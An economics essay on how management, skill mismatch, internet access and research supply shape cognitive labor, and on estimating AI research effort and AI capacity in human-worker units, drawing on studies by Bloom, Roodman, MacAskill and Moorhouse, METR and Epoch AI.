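Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen interviewed managers at more than 11,000 firms in 34 countries for *Management as a Technology?* (2016). Interviewers scored how each firm monitored its work, set targets, and promoted or dismissed people. Differences in management accounted for about 30 percent of the gap in total factor productivity between countries. That estimate is partly correlational, because well-run firms also tend to be in places with better courts, schools and suppliers.

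An experiment in India gives stronger evidence that management itself matters. *Does Management Matter?* (2013), by Bloom and colleagues, covers 28 textile plants near Mumbai. Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at every plant, then four more months helping a randomly chosen group fix them. Productivity in that group rose by 17 percent in the first year, with the same workers and mostly the same machines. Defects fell, and the plants held less yarn in stock.

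Nine years after the experiment, the treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted but were still clearly better run than the others. Seventeen firms in one industry are a narrow base for a global figure. If the 17 percent gain held across an economy, though, it would matter about as much as an extra year and a half of schooling per worker.

### Graduates in jobs below their training

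In the OECD's 2023 Survey of Adult Skills, about 23 percent of workers had a higher qualification than their job required. They earned about 12 percent less than equally educated people in jobs that matched their qualifications. Multiplying these figures gives a loss of 2.8 percent of total pay, which is small next to the other channels. This is probably an overestimate, because some of these workers have a degree but weak skills and would not have suited a more demanding job.

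Edwin Leuven and Hessel Oosterbeek reviewed many studies of overeducation in *Overeducation and Mismatch in the Labor Market* (2011). They found that a year of schooling beyond what a job requires raises pay about half as much as a required year. If a required year raises pay by 9 percent, a surplus year raises it by about 4.5 percent. A graduate with 16 years of schooling in a job that requires 12 then supplies exp(−4 × 0.045) = 0.84 times the labor that the Mincer formula assigns to her.

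Deducting for underused skills counts the loss twice if the forecaster uses a country's own Mincer return. The survey behind that return includes graduates who drive taxis, and their low pay already lowers the average return. The deduction applies only to estimates that value schooling at another country's returns or rely on test scores.

### Who is online

Cognitive work increasingly requires an internet connection, and using AI nearly always does. ITU (2026), the UN agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76 percent of the world, use the internet, which leaves 2 billion offline.

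| | High-income countries | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| People using the internet | 93% | 32% |
| People who own a mobile phone | over 95% | 57% |
| People within reach of 5G | 86% | 4% |
| Monthly data per mobile broadband subscription | 20 GB | 3.4 GB |

The lower two rows are rough guides to connection quality. An accountant who can send messages on a phone but can't open a shared spreadsheet counts as online in the first row.

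Missing cell towers explain little of the gap. About 97 percent of people live within reach of at least a 3G network, so although 24 percent are offline, at most 3 percent lack a signal. The rest are offline because of cost or a lack of devices or skills. In sub-Saharan Africa, 60 percent of people live in range of mobile broadband but don't use it, according to figures from the industry group GSMA in *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026).

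The median price of a basic mobile data plan is 1.2 percent of average income worldwide and 6.1 percent in the least developed countries. ITU (2025) found that 5 GB of mobile data cost more than 10 percent of average monthly income in nine out of ten low-income economies, and about 20 percent for the poorest 40 percent of people in the poorest countries. A fixed line, which office work usually needs, costs over a quarter of average income in a low-income country, according to ITU's *Affordability of ICT services* (2025).

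### What fast internet did to jobs

Faster internet should let people use more of their skills. The best-known evidence comes from ten undersea cables that landed on Africa's coasts between 2009 and 2012. *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa* (Hjort and Poulsen, 2019) compared places close to the national fiber network with places a little farther away, before and after each country's cable arrived. Engineering delays affect when a cable arrives, so the timing should have little to do with local job markets.

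They found that the probability of having a job rose by 4.6 percentage points in one set of household surveys, 7.7 points in another and 2.2 points in South Africa's labor force survey. Most of the added employment was in higher-skill occupations, but less educated people gained too.

Roodman (2024), in a comment on Hjort and Poulsen's *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa* that shares its title, reworked the paper's geographic analysis. Hjort and Poulsen had counted a place as connected if it lay within about 560 meters of a fiber line, but living beside a line does little for access if the nearest junction is in another town. Most Africans get broadband from cell towers, which reach much farther than 560 meters, and many surveys record locations too imprecisely for that cutoff. In one of the surveys, 3G coverage was lower in the "connected" places than in the comparison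 group.

| Version | Average effect on employment | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.6 points | 1.2 |
| After correcting data and locations | 2.6 points | 0.7 |
| With wider zones that match 3G coverage better | 0.4 to 0.5 points | 0.7 |

The estimate in the last row is compatible with both no effect and a gain of almost two points, so Roodman's reanalysis doesn't show that fast internet is useless. But it does remove the basis for the original numbers. Hjort and Poulsen interpreted brighter night lights near the cables as economic growth, when the increase came mainly from a change of satellites.

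Gaurav Chiplunkar and Pinelopi Goldberg used maps of mobile coverage instead of distance to a cable in *The Employment Effects of Mobile Internet in Developing Countries* (2022), and found that 3G raised employment among both men and women. Much of women's new work was unpaid farm labor or small trading, which adds more to total hours than to cognitive hours. A forecaster who models better connections as a rise in cognitive labor is therefore relying mostly on a plausible assumption. Any resulting jobs belong in the estimate of the share of people employed, not the quality of an hour of work.

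### Access to AI

Poor internet connections also affect how much AI changes existing jobs. In *Buffer or Bottleneck?*, an ILO and World Bank paper, Gmyrek, Winkler and Garganta (2024) combined household surveys from Latin America and the Caribbean with scores for how far generative AI could perform each occupation's tasks. They estimated each worker's chance of using a computer at work from occupation, age, education and the country's level of internet use. If 23 percent of a group's jobs could benefit from AI, and 70 percent of the group use computers, 16 percent can benefit in practice.

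An estimated 2 to 5 percent of jobs in Latin America and the Caribbean are at risk of full automation by AI. Another 8 to 14 percent could become more productive with AI, and the effect on a further 14 to 21 percent is unclear. In Nicaragua, Guatemala and Honduras, about half of the automatable jobs involve no computer, which temporarily protects those workers. But the lack of digital tools also keeps workers from benefiting from AI. Across the region, it affects nearly half of the jobs that AI could improve, or about 6 percent of all employment. That exceeds the share of jobs at risk of full automation, so the lack of digital tools holds back more jobs than it could protect.

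In Mexico and Peru, 5.1 to 5.4 percent of workers hold jobs that AI could improve and use a computer at work, while 8.5 to 8.7 percent hold such jobs but do not use a computer at work. In New Zealand, a rich country, the figures are 11.8 and 2.3 percent.

The computer data come mostly from surveys in the 2010s, and a shopkeeper can now use AI on a phone. The judgments about AI date from 2023, before agents could finish long tasks by themselves, so some of the unclear group has probably moved toward automation since. The ILO updated its occupation scores in *Generative AI and Jobs* (2025) and found 34 percent of jobs in high-income countries exposed to generative AI, compared with 11 percent in low-income ones.

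Data on actual use show a gap that is widening in absolute terms. The first two columns come from Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) and the third from its *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026).

| Working-age people using generative AI | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% |
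| Difference in points | 9.8 | 10.6 | 12.1 |
| North divided by South | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.79 |

The Global North's lead over the Global South in AI use has barely changed in relative terms. Income alone doesn't determine how much a country uses AI: 70.1 percent of working-age people use it in the United Arab Emirates, but only 31.3 percent do in the United States, which ranks 21st. Language also matters. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* finds that countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, use AI less than their income and internet access would predict.

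Microsoft builds these figures from activity on its own products, then scales them up using estimates of desktop ownership and of how much people use phones instead (*AI Diffusion Technical Report*, 2025). The method is weakest where most people have only a phone. Anyone who used an AI product during the period counts as a user, so a student who tried a chatbot once counts the same as a programmer who runs agents all day.

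### Counting each barrier once

All these barriers lower output, and the production function offers two places to record them. Let u be the fraction of their skill that people can put to use. Then

Y = A K^α (u × h × L)^(1−α) = [A × u^(1−α)] K^α (h × L)^(1−α)

The left-hand version treats the barrier as lower labor quality, and the right-hand version treats it as lower TFP. Both give the same output, so a forecaster may use either, but not both.

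Country B illustrates the effect of getting this wrong. After the adjustment for schooling, its 52,500 cognitive hours are equivalent to 28,800 of Country A's. If that is B's whole labor input, α is 0.4, and barriers limit people to using 60 percent of their skill, then TFP is multiplied by 0.6^0.6 = 0.74.

| Where the forecaster puts the barrier | Labor input | Effect on TFP | Implied output, compared with actual |
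|---|---|---|---|
| Labor quality | 17,300 | 1.00 | 100% |
| TFP | 28,800 | 0.74 | 100% |
| Both | 17,300 | 0.74 | 74% |

In the last row, B's measured economy is a quarter smaller than its actual one. Its measured wage bill is too small by the same proportion, so a given dollar amount of AI work looks 36 percent larger relative to wages than it should.

The mistake is easy to make with published data. The Penn World Table calculates TFP as whatever output remains after capital and schooling, so it already includes every barrier in this section. Someone who takes that TFP figure and then discounts B's workers for bad management has counted bad management twice. The same goes for other common sources:

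| Source | What it already includes |
|---|---|
| Schooling or test scores, priced at another country's returns | Skill only |
| A country's own Mincer return | Skill, and graduates in jobs below their training |
| HCI+ | Skill and employment |
| Local wages | Skill, equipment, management, discrimination and institutions |
| Migrants' wages in a rich country | Skill, plus some loss from language and licensing |

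Using wages as the measure produces the largest error. B's pay is a tenth of A's, so measured by pay its cognitive hours are worth 5,250 of A's. On Hendricks and Schoellman's estimate, skill explains a factor of 4.0 of that gap and surroundings the other 2.5, so measured by skill alone B's hours are worth about 13,200 of A's. A forecaster who starts from pay and then deducts for surroundings counts surroundings twice and ends up with 2,100, less than a sixth of the skill-based figure.

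### Barriers that also hold back AI

Placing a barrier in TFP or in labor quality gives the same output today but different forecasts, because a barrier in TFP reduces the output of both people and AI, while a barrier in labor quality applies only to people. A barrier therefore belongs in TFP if it would also limit AI, as power cuts and slow courts would, and in labor quality if it would not, as with a law school that rejects women.

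Suppose B acquires AI that could do 28,800 hours of A-quality work in good conditions and can fully replace people. Capital stays fixed and people again use 60 percent of their skill.

| Barrier | Share of its capacity AI can use | Rise in B's output |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back people only | 100% | 80% |
| Holds back people and AI equally | 60% | 52% |
| Holds back AI more, as missing digital records would | 30% | 28% |

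The spread resembles the one in the dispute over why skilled workers in poor countries produce less, and it has a similar cause. A forecaster who discounts B's people for its institutions but assumes AI works at full strength there would be choosing the first row by default, and would probably be too optimistic.

The available evidence suggests that many barriers affect AI. Garg and colleagues found that income and internet use were the strongest predictors of the share of a country's work that technology could take over. Automation looked more feasible where firms had machinery, digital records and connected systems, and less feasible where a task depended on local knowledge or trusted relationships. AI plays a material part in about 35 percent of the exposed tasks in the poorest countries and more than 70 percent in the richest. These are associations, so they don't prove that laying cables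 or digitizing records would close the gap.

AI can also weaken some barriers that hold people back. Erik Brynjolfsson, Xiang Hui and Meng Liu found in *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* (2019) that exports on eBay rose by 10.9 percent when the platform introduced a better machine translation system. In the middle row, if AI also raised the usable share of everyone's capacity from 60 to 70 percent, B's output would rise by 66 percent instead of 52. The extra gain would come from people and AI working under better conditions, so a forecaster should record it as higher TFP, not as more AI labor.

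A lack of business advice is a harder barrier to remove than language. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2023), by Nicholas Otis and colleagues, reports an experiment that gave a random half of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business mentor on WhatsApp. On average, the mentor made no difference to revenue and profit. Entrepreneurs who were already doing well gained 15 to 20 percent, depending on the version of the paper, while those who were struggling did 8 to 10 percent worse. The struggling entrepreneurs had asked for help with harder problems, which may have required customers, credit or staff that the mentor could not supply.

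## The supply of research labor

Forecasts of long-run growth often compare AI with only the people who produce new ideas, a much smaller group than all cognitive workers. Extra labor raises output once, but a new idea raises A, total factor productivity, for every worker and machine that can use it. AI that took over the world's contract reviews would make economies richer by a fixed amount, while AI that sped up research could make them grow faster. Korinek and colleagues allow for only a small effect from faster research by 2030, but this effect often dominates longer forecasts.

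About ten million people do research for a living, less than 1 percent of the middle estimate of 1.16 billion cognitive worker-years. AI work equal to that small a share could therefore double the world's research labor, if the AI is good enough to do research.

### From researchers to growth

Economists link research to growth with an idea production function:

growth rate of A = θ × S^λ × A^(−β)

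S is the number of effective researchers and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 when researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β is positive when ideas get harder to find as technology advances. A common choice is λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4.

Suppose A grows by 1.25 percent a year and the number of researchers doubles overnight. Growth jumps to 1.25 × 2^0.75 = 2.1 percent. Once A has risen by 10 percent, the same researchers produce growth about a fifth lower than at the start, because the easier ideas are gone. In the long run, A ends up 24 percent higher than it would have been, and growth returns to its old rate. Steady growth requires a steadily growing research workforce:

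long-run growth of A = λ × (growth of S) ÷ β

With S growing by 4 percent a year, this gives 0.75 × 4 / 2.4 = 1.25 percent. The growth rate of research labor therefore matters to a forecaster at least as much as its level.

### Counting researchers

Statistical agencies follow the OECD's *Frascati Manual* (2015), which defines researchers as professionals who conceive or create new knowledge. The agencies count full-time equivalents, so a professor who spends 40 percent of the year on research counts as 0.4 of a researcher.

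The *UNESCO Science Report* (2021) puts the number of researchers worldwide at 8.9 million in 2018, up 13.7 percent in four years. The United Nations' *Sustainable Development Goals Report 2022* gives 1,342 researchers per million people in 2020, which implies a total of about 10.5 million. Two years of hiring can't explain so large a difference, so a growth rate should use data from a single series.

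A change in definition can also shift a country's count of researchers by more than years of hiring. When China adopted the OECD's definition in 2009, its count fell from about 1.6 million to 1.2 million. Ten years later, China had about 2.1 million researchers, compared with 1.6 million in the United States.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, 2020) measures research labor by spending instead of head count. It divides US investment in research and other intellectual property by the average pay of highly educated workers. A laboratory that spends $3 million a year when such workers earn $150,000 counts as 20 effective researchers, even if it employs only 12 and spends the rest on equipment. The method also counts a researcher who earns twice the average as two, which roughly adjusts for quality.

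| Measure | Level | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO, full-time equivalents | 8.9 million in 2018 | 3.3% (2014–2018) |
| United Nations, researchers per million people × population | 10.5 million in 2020 | 3.9% (2010–2020) |
| Bloom and colleagues, US spending ÷ pay | 23 times the 1930s level | 4.3% since the 1930s |

US productivity growth did not speed up as research effort multiplied. Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the rate of productivity growth divided by the number of effective researchers. Research productivity fell 41-fold, or about 5 percent a year, halving roughly every 13 years. They found the same pattern in individual technologies. For example, doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

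The size of the fall in research productivity depends on what counts as constant progress. Thomas Philippon argues in *Additive Growth* (2022) that productivity rises by roughly equal amounts each year, not equal percentages. US productivity roughly tripled over Bloom and colleagues' period, so measuring progress in absolute amounts cuts their 41-fold fall to about 14-fold. Ideas still get harder to find by this measure, but a given increase in research labor produces more growth than the 41-fold figure implies.

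### Unequal researchers

A head count gives a Nobel laureate and a struggling doctoral student the same weight. Alfred Lotka found in 1926 that the number of scientists who publish n papers falls roughly in proportion to 1/n². For every hundred authors with one paper, about 25 have two and one has ten. If the pattern holds up to a maximum of 100 papers per author, the 6 percent of authors with ten or more write 45 percent of all papers.

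Citations are distributed even more unequally. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse of the research organization Forethought use them as evidence that exceptional researchers in some fields can be hundreds of times as productive as their peers.

Weighting researchers by output changes both the estimated supply of research labor and its growth. Losing a few of the most productive people could reduce a field's output more than losing half its ordinary members. Growth in the number of researchers overstates growth in research input if each new cohort is less able than the last. Ekerdt and Wu (2024) attribute about half of the apparent duplication of research effort to this decline in average ability, which occurs because the most gifted people tend to become researchers first. Weights based on citations are imperfect because citations partly reflect fashion,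 language and the prestige of a researcher's employer.

### People who never become researchers

Many people with the ability to do research never do any. Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues linked patents to US tax records for 1.2 million inventors in *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019). Children with parents in the top 1 percent by income were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families below the median. White children were about three times as likely to become inventors as Black children, and women made up less than a fifth of inventors.

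Ability explains only part of these gaps. Among children in New York City, third-grade math scores accounted for less than a third of the gap between rich and poor. Exposure to inventors seems to matter a great deal. Children who moved to areas with many inventors were more likely to patent as adults, and tended to do so in the same kinds of technology as those inventors. Girls were influenced by the number of women inventors around them, but not by the number of men.

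Bell and colleagues estimate that the United States would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from poorer families invented at the rate of white men from high-income families. That is an upper bound on what policy could achieve, because the calculation closes every gap, including any due to preferences.

The losses are probably larger in poor countries. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaulé, 2020) traced the careers of about 4,700 teenagers who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, where scores measure talent independently of the quality of a country's universities. Among contestants with the same score, those from low-income countries went on to publish 34 percent fewer mathematics papers and receive 56 percent fewer citations than those from high-income countries.

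If country B's gifted teenagers follow the same pattern, giving them the careers of their counterparts in A would raise the number of papers they produce by 52 percent and their citations by 127 percent. Some of them may now be excellent engineers or bankers, so B's economy would gain less than its mathematics would. Migration could recover part of the loss. Agarwal, Gaulé and two colleagues later estimated that removing the financial obstacles to studying abroad could raise the scientific output of future cohorts by up to 42 percent.

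Potential research supply is therefore several times actual supply, even without population growth. At the present growth rate of 4 percent a year, the research workforce would take 35 years to quadruple, so untapped talent could sustain that rate for decades. This talent takes years to develop, though. A ten-year-old who discovers an interest in chemistry now will not run a laboratory until the 2040s, so actual supply is the better baseline for a forecast of the next decade. AI could also help develop untapped talent, for example by tutoring students whose schools have no physics teacher, and a forecaster should count that gain as human research labor.

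### AI effort against human effort

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could soon drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They start by noting that human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while AI cognitive labor grows more than 500 times faster.

They support the human figure in two ways. The claim of "less than 5%" links to a chart of researchers per million people, which leaves out population growth. Their calculation uses 4 percent, based on Bloom and colleagues. They describe that series as worldwide, although it measures US spending. The error makes little difference because the United Nations' figures also give about 4 percent for the world.

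The AI figure comes from multiplying two trends:

- **Efficiency, about 10 times a year.** Computing power for the largest training runs grows about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold. Together they give 13.5, which the paper rounds down to 10. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that developers use all of this progress to run models of the same quality more cheaply. As a check, they note that the price of a given level of performance fell from $20 to $0.04 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in less than three years.
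- **Computing power for running models, about 2.5 times a year.**

The product is 25, so the number of AI researchers of a given quality could grow 25-fold a year. That is an increase of 2,400 percent, and 2,400 divided by 4 is 600.

This ratio depends on the period over which growth is measured. Measured monthly, AI effort grows by 31 percent and human effort by 0.33 percent, a ratio of 94. With continuous compounding, the ratio is 82. Doubling times express the gap more fairly. On these figures, AI research effort doubles every 11 weeks and human effort every 18 years.

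A growth rate also doesn't give the starting level. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers needed to make the same contribution. AI reaches parity when it contributes as much as doubling the number of human researchers would. If AI now supplies 0.1 percent of human research effort, it reaches parity in 2.2 years on their trend. If its work is worth only a tenth of that, parity comes about nine months later. The date of parity therefore depends much less on the present quality of AI's work than on whether the 25-fold trend continues.

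The definition counts contributions, but the 25-fold figure counts copies of a model. The paper connects them by assuming that contributions rise in proportion to the number of copies, and acknowledges room for disagreement.

They convert research effort into progress with the idea production function, using λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. They calculate that a century of progress in ten years requires research effort to roughly double every year. In their conservative scenario, with no further growth in training runs, AI effort grows fivefold a year after parity, which they say would produce more than three hundred years of progress in a decade. Solving the equation exactly gives 2.2-fold annual growth for the first figure and about 280 years for the second, but neither correction undermines their conclusion.

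### Duplication, experiments and equipment

A λ below 1 already allows for some duplication. At 0.75, a hundred times as many researchers produce ideas about 32 times as fast, and at 0.5 only ten times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that λ might be closer to 1 for AI, because adding AI researchers doesn't lower their average ability as adding people does. But λ could plausibly be lower for AI instead, because a million copies of one model may have much the same ideas, unlike a million people with different teachers and careers.

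Physical work is the more serious objection. The simple version of the argument treats research as pure thought, but a biologist has to wait for cells to grow. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse add physical inputs such as laboratories and technicians:

research effort = C^0.7 × P^0.3

C is cognitive labor and P is physical input. The exponent of 0.7 on C comes from labor's share of US research spending. If P doesn't grow, C has to grow about 43 percent faster to maintain the rate of progress that would result if both grew at the same rate. AI could easily provide that growth in the scenarios considered.

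That formula has an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, so enough cognitive labor can make up for any shortage of laboratories. If the elasticity is instead 0.5, the value Korinek and colleagues use between tasks, and the weights stay the same, unlimited cognitive labor can raise research effort by a factor of at most 1/0.3 = 3.3 while P stays fixed. Growth in A would jump from 1.25 to 3.1 percent a year and then fade. Fitting a century of progress into a decade would take growth of about 12.5 percent a year.

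Some experiments also have to run one after another. The economist Philip Trammell suggested to MacAskill and Moorhouse a version of their model in which progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort, because researchers do the parallel work first. In that version, multiplying effort by ten million raises productivity growth to about 20 percent a year, only slightly above the rate they need for a tenfold acceleration. They concede in a footnote that the case "no longer seems clear" once ideas also get harder to find.

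They reply that average progress could be very fast even if medicine and particle physics made no progress, because mathematics, computer science and computational biology need few experiments. They add that AI researchers could reanalyze old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of thought on designing the rest. Firms would also have a strong reason to build more laboratories, so P would not stay fixed.

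These are good reasons to expect a large acceleration in some fields. They are weaker reasons to expect one across the whole economy, because people spend much of their income on things that mathematics doesn't make cheaper. The main question is probably how fast P can grow, and data on researchers can't answer it.

### How much research AI already does

AI does most of its research on AI itself. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (Anthropic, September 2026) proposes three measures of progress inside AI companies, including the share of research and development that AI performs. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, led 26 percent of this work at the company in August. The figure was below 1 percent in February.

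Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides a leading AI company's research into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rates how far AI automates each task on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise, and at level 5 it needs no human involvement.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic applied the scale:

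1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents.
2. It grouped them into a hierarchy of 542 entries, 378 of which are the most detailed categories.
3. Claude investigated how staff carry out each kind of task and how much AI contributes.
4. A separate copy of Claude assigned the automation level.

More than 90 percent of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, and none was fully autonomous. The obvious weakness is that Claude rated Claude's role in the work, and a model could overrate that role or miss human work that leaves no written trace, such as a conversation that leads someone to drop a bad idea. A constant bias would less easily explain the rise from under 1 to 26 percent, although small improvements can also push many tasks over a threshold at once. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access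 to its internal data so that they can monitor the figures.

The share of work that AI leads is different from AI research effort as MacAskill and Moorhouse define it. If the 26 percent of work that Claude leads took no human time and the other tasks took as long as before, people would finish all the work in 74 percent of the time, a speedup of 1.35. The speedup would be lower if people spent time supervising Claude, and higher if Claude also helped with the other tasks.

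Choosing what to do next may be the hardest part of research to automate. *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, in The Next Web, describes another Anthropic experiment, in which Claude proposed the next step at difficult moments in real research sessions. Its choice was at least as good as the human researcher's 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. People are more likely to choose badly at difficult moments, so the results may overstate Claude's ability.

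METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing staff to measure the company's pace of progress. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. METR tentatively attributed 80 percent of the speedup to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Its estimate of the speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the comparison includes other companies' models.

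METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check much of the reasoning. More generally, CSET, a Georgetown University research center, found in *When AI Builds AI* that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary company releases.

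METR's estimate allows a rough comparison with MacAskill and Moorhouse's definition of parity. If Anthropic doubled its pace and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace 1.8-fold. With λ = 0.75, that requires 1.8^(1/0.75) = 2.2 times as much research effort. AI would then be adding slightly more effort than the existing staff, which is parity within one company. Applying the same 80 percent to METR's range gives 1.1 to 3.4 times as much effort.

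Even this calculation probably understates how much labor AI supplies, because AI research also needs computing power for experiments. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that AI progress doubles only when staff work about five times as fast. Redwood reads an earlier Anthropic estimate as implying that staff would have to work around 40 times as fast, which it considers far too pessimistic. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula with physical inputs, a doubling takes only 3.7 times as much cognitive labor. AI companies can run many experiments at once on the computers they already own, whereas drug companies must wait years for patients' results and would probably get a much smaller speedup from the same amount of AI labor.

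## Expressing AI capacity in human-worker units

Forecasters who compare AI labor with human labor have to convert units, because AI companies count chips and tokens while statisticians count workers and hours. They have tried three ways to convert between these units, based on the computation a brain performs, the speed at which people think, and the number of tokens AI uses on work that takes a person a known time. For one company in one month, the results range from about 100,000 workers to 80 million.

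Those figures come from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025). It estimates how many digital workers OpenAI could run on GPT-5, then its main model, and considers only tasks that GPT-5 could already do.

### OpenAI's tokens in October 2025

Denain and colleagues estimated OpenAI's daily output of tokens in two ways, from its chips and from its customers' use.

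Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has the equivalent of 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips and that about 44 percent of them, or 480,000, run models for users. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second, so together they could perform 8.3 × 10^25 a day. Chips that run language models spend most of their time waiting for data, and Epoch assumes they reach 5 to 30 percent of their peak. At 12 percent, the total is 10^25 operations a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which gives 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Epoch rounds this to 10 to 100 trillion.

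ChatGPT's users were probably sending about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, that is 16 trillion tokens a day. Adding 25% for companies that use GPT-5 through their own software gives 20 trillion.

Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. As a check, Epoch cites Google's figure of 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, about 32 trillion a day. The comparison is loose because Google counted tokens processed, which normally include text the models read as well as text they write.

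The 19 trillion also includes everything people asked ChatGPT, from contract summaries to recipes. The resulting number of workers therefore measures the labor OpenAI could deploy if it used all of this capacity for work, not the work GPT-5 was doing.

### Three conversions

**Brain computation.** If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, it performs 8.6 × 10^19 in 24 hours. Chips that perform 10^25 operations in 24 hours would therefore match about 116,000 brains running nonstop, which Epoch rounds to 100,000. People work about eight hours a day, so the same chips would match the brain computation of about 350,000 people during their working days.

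The 10^15 figure is very uncertain, and the method also assumes that AI needs as many operations as a brain to do the same work. The worked example in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* uses 10^14 operations for an hour of cognitive work, while a brain at Epoch's rate performs 3.6 × 10^18, 36,000 times as many. *GATE*, which puts digital workers into a growth model, lets the computation required vary by task instead of using a single figure.

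**Thinking speed.** Epoch estimates that people think at around 380 words a minute, or 182,400 words in eight hours. A token is about three-quarters of a word, so a worker processes roughly 240,000 tokens a day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens a day by 240,000 gives 80 million workers.

This assumes that a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thought. Epoch doubts this, noting that GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest. On harder tasks, the assumption can instead overstate AI capacity, because a model may write thousands of words of reasoning about something an expert recognizes immediately.

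**Matched tasks.** METR timed people on software tasks, such as debugging a program, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour workday of such tasks would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens a day would be enough to do the work of 2.4 to 24 million people.

Multiplying by eight treats a day's project as eight separate one-hour tasks. Longer projects usually require an agent to track more material and correct more of its own mistakes, so the true number of tokens per day could be higher and the number of workers lower.

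| Conversion | One worker's day | OpenAI's daily supply | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain computation | 8.6 × 10^19 operations (24 hours) | 10^25 operations | about 100,000 |
| Thinking speed | 240,000 tokens | 19 trillion tokens | 80 million |
| Matched tasks | 800,000 to 8 million tokens | 19 trillion tokens | 2.4 to 24 million |

Epoch combined its estimates from thinking speed and matched tasks into a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. It left out the brain method, whose result it described as about 500 times smaller, although 7 million is only 70 times that method's 100,000.

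Most of the uncertainty comes from converting tokens into worker-days. Estimates of OpenAI's token count differ by a factor of 10 at most, and the usage data support a figure near the lower end. Estimates of tokens per worker-day run from 240,000 to 8 million, a factor of 33. Better data on how many tokens a finished piece of work takes would therefore narrow the interval more than better data on OpenAI's chips.

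### Capacity since then

In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity, measured in operations per second, had grown 2.6-fold. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that the two rates differ because operations per second leave out much of the improvement in newer chips. Agents work with long documents and long records of their own actions, and they are often limited more by how fast a chip can fetch these from memory than by how fast it does arithmetic.

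If OpenAI's capacity grew at the same pace as the world's and tokens per task stayed constant, Epoch's estimate of 7 million digital workers would rise to 32 million by October 2026. But OpenAI may have bought chips faster or slower than the world as a whole, and newer models use different numbers of tokens per task.

Li and Bye started from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory rather than from tokens. This memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can build. They converted the shipments into chips, and then into the number of agents that could run at once. A week has 168 hours and a full-time job takes about 40, so an agent running nonstop works as many hours as 4.2 employees. Their 33 to 171 million top-tier agents would therefore work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time workers.

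In annual hours, the range is 0.29 to 1.5 trillion, or 11 to 58 percent of the middle estimate of the world's cognitive hours, 2.6 trillion. If the same chips ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, they could support 1.9 billion agents, which would supply more than six times that estimate. The choice of model changes the result 11- to 58-fold, much more than a year of growth in capacity does.

Li and Bye acknowledge that agents work much faster than people but with varying quality. By their method, an agent that fixes a bug in six minutes supplies a tenth of an hour of labor, even if a programmer would have needed a whole afternoon.

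### Tokens per workday

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) converts tokens at 500,000 per researcher-day, about twice the thinking-speed figure. At that rate, a leading developer that can produce 10^13 tokens a day could run 20 million AI researchers, with a range of 2 to 200 million. The estimate applies once AI reaches expert level at about today's running costs. Its unit is a top AI researcher, so it measures potential AI research effort rather than general cognitive labor.

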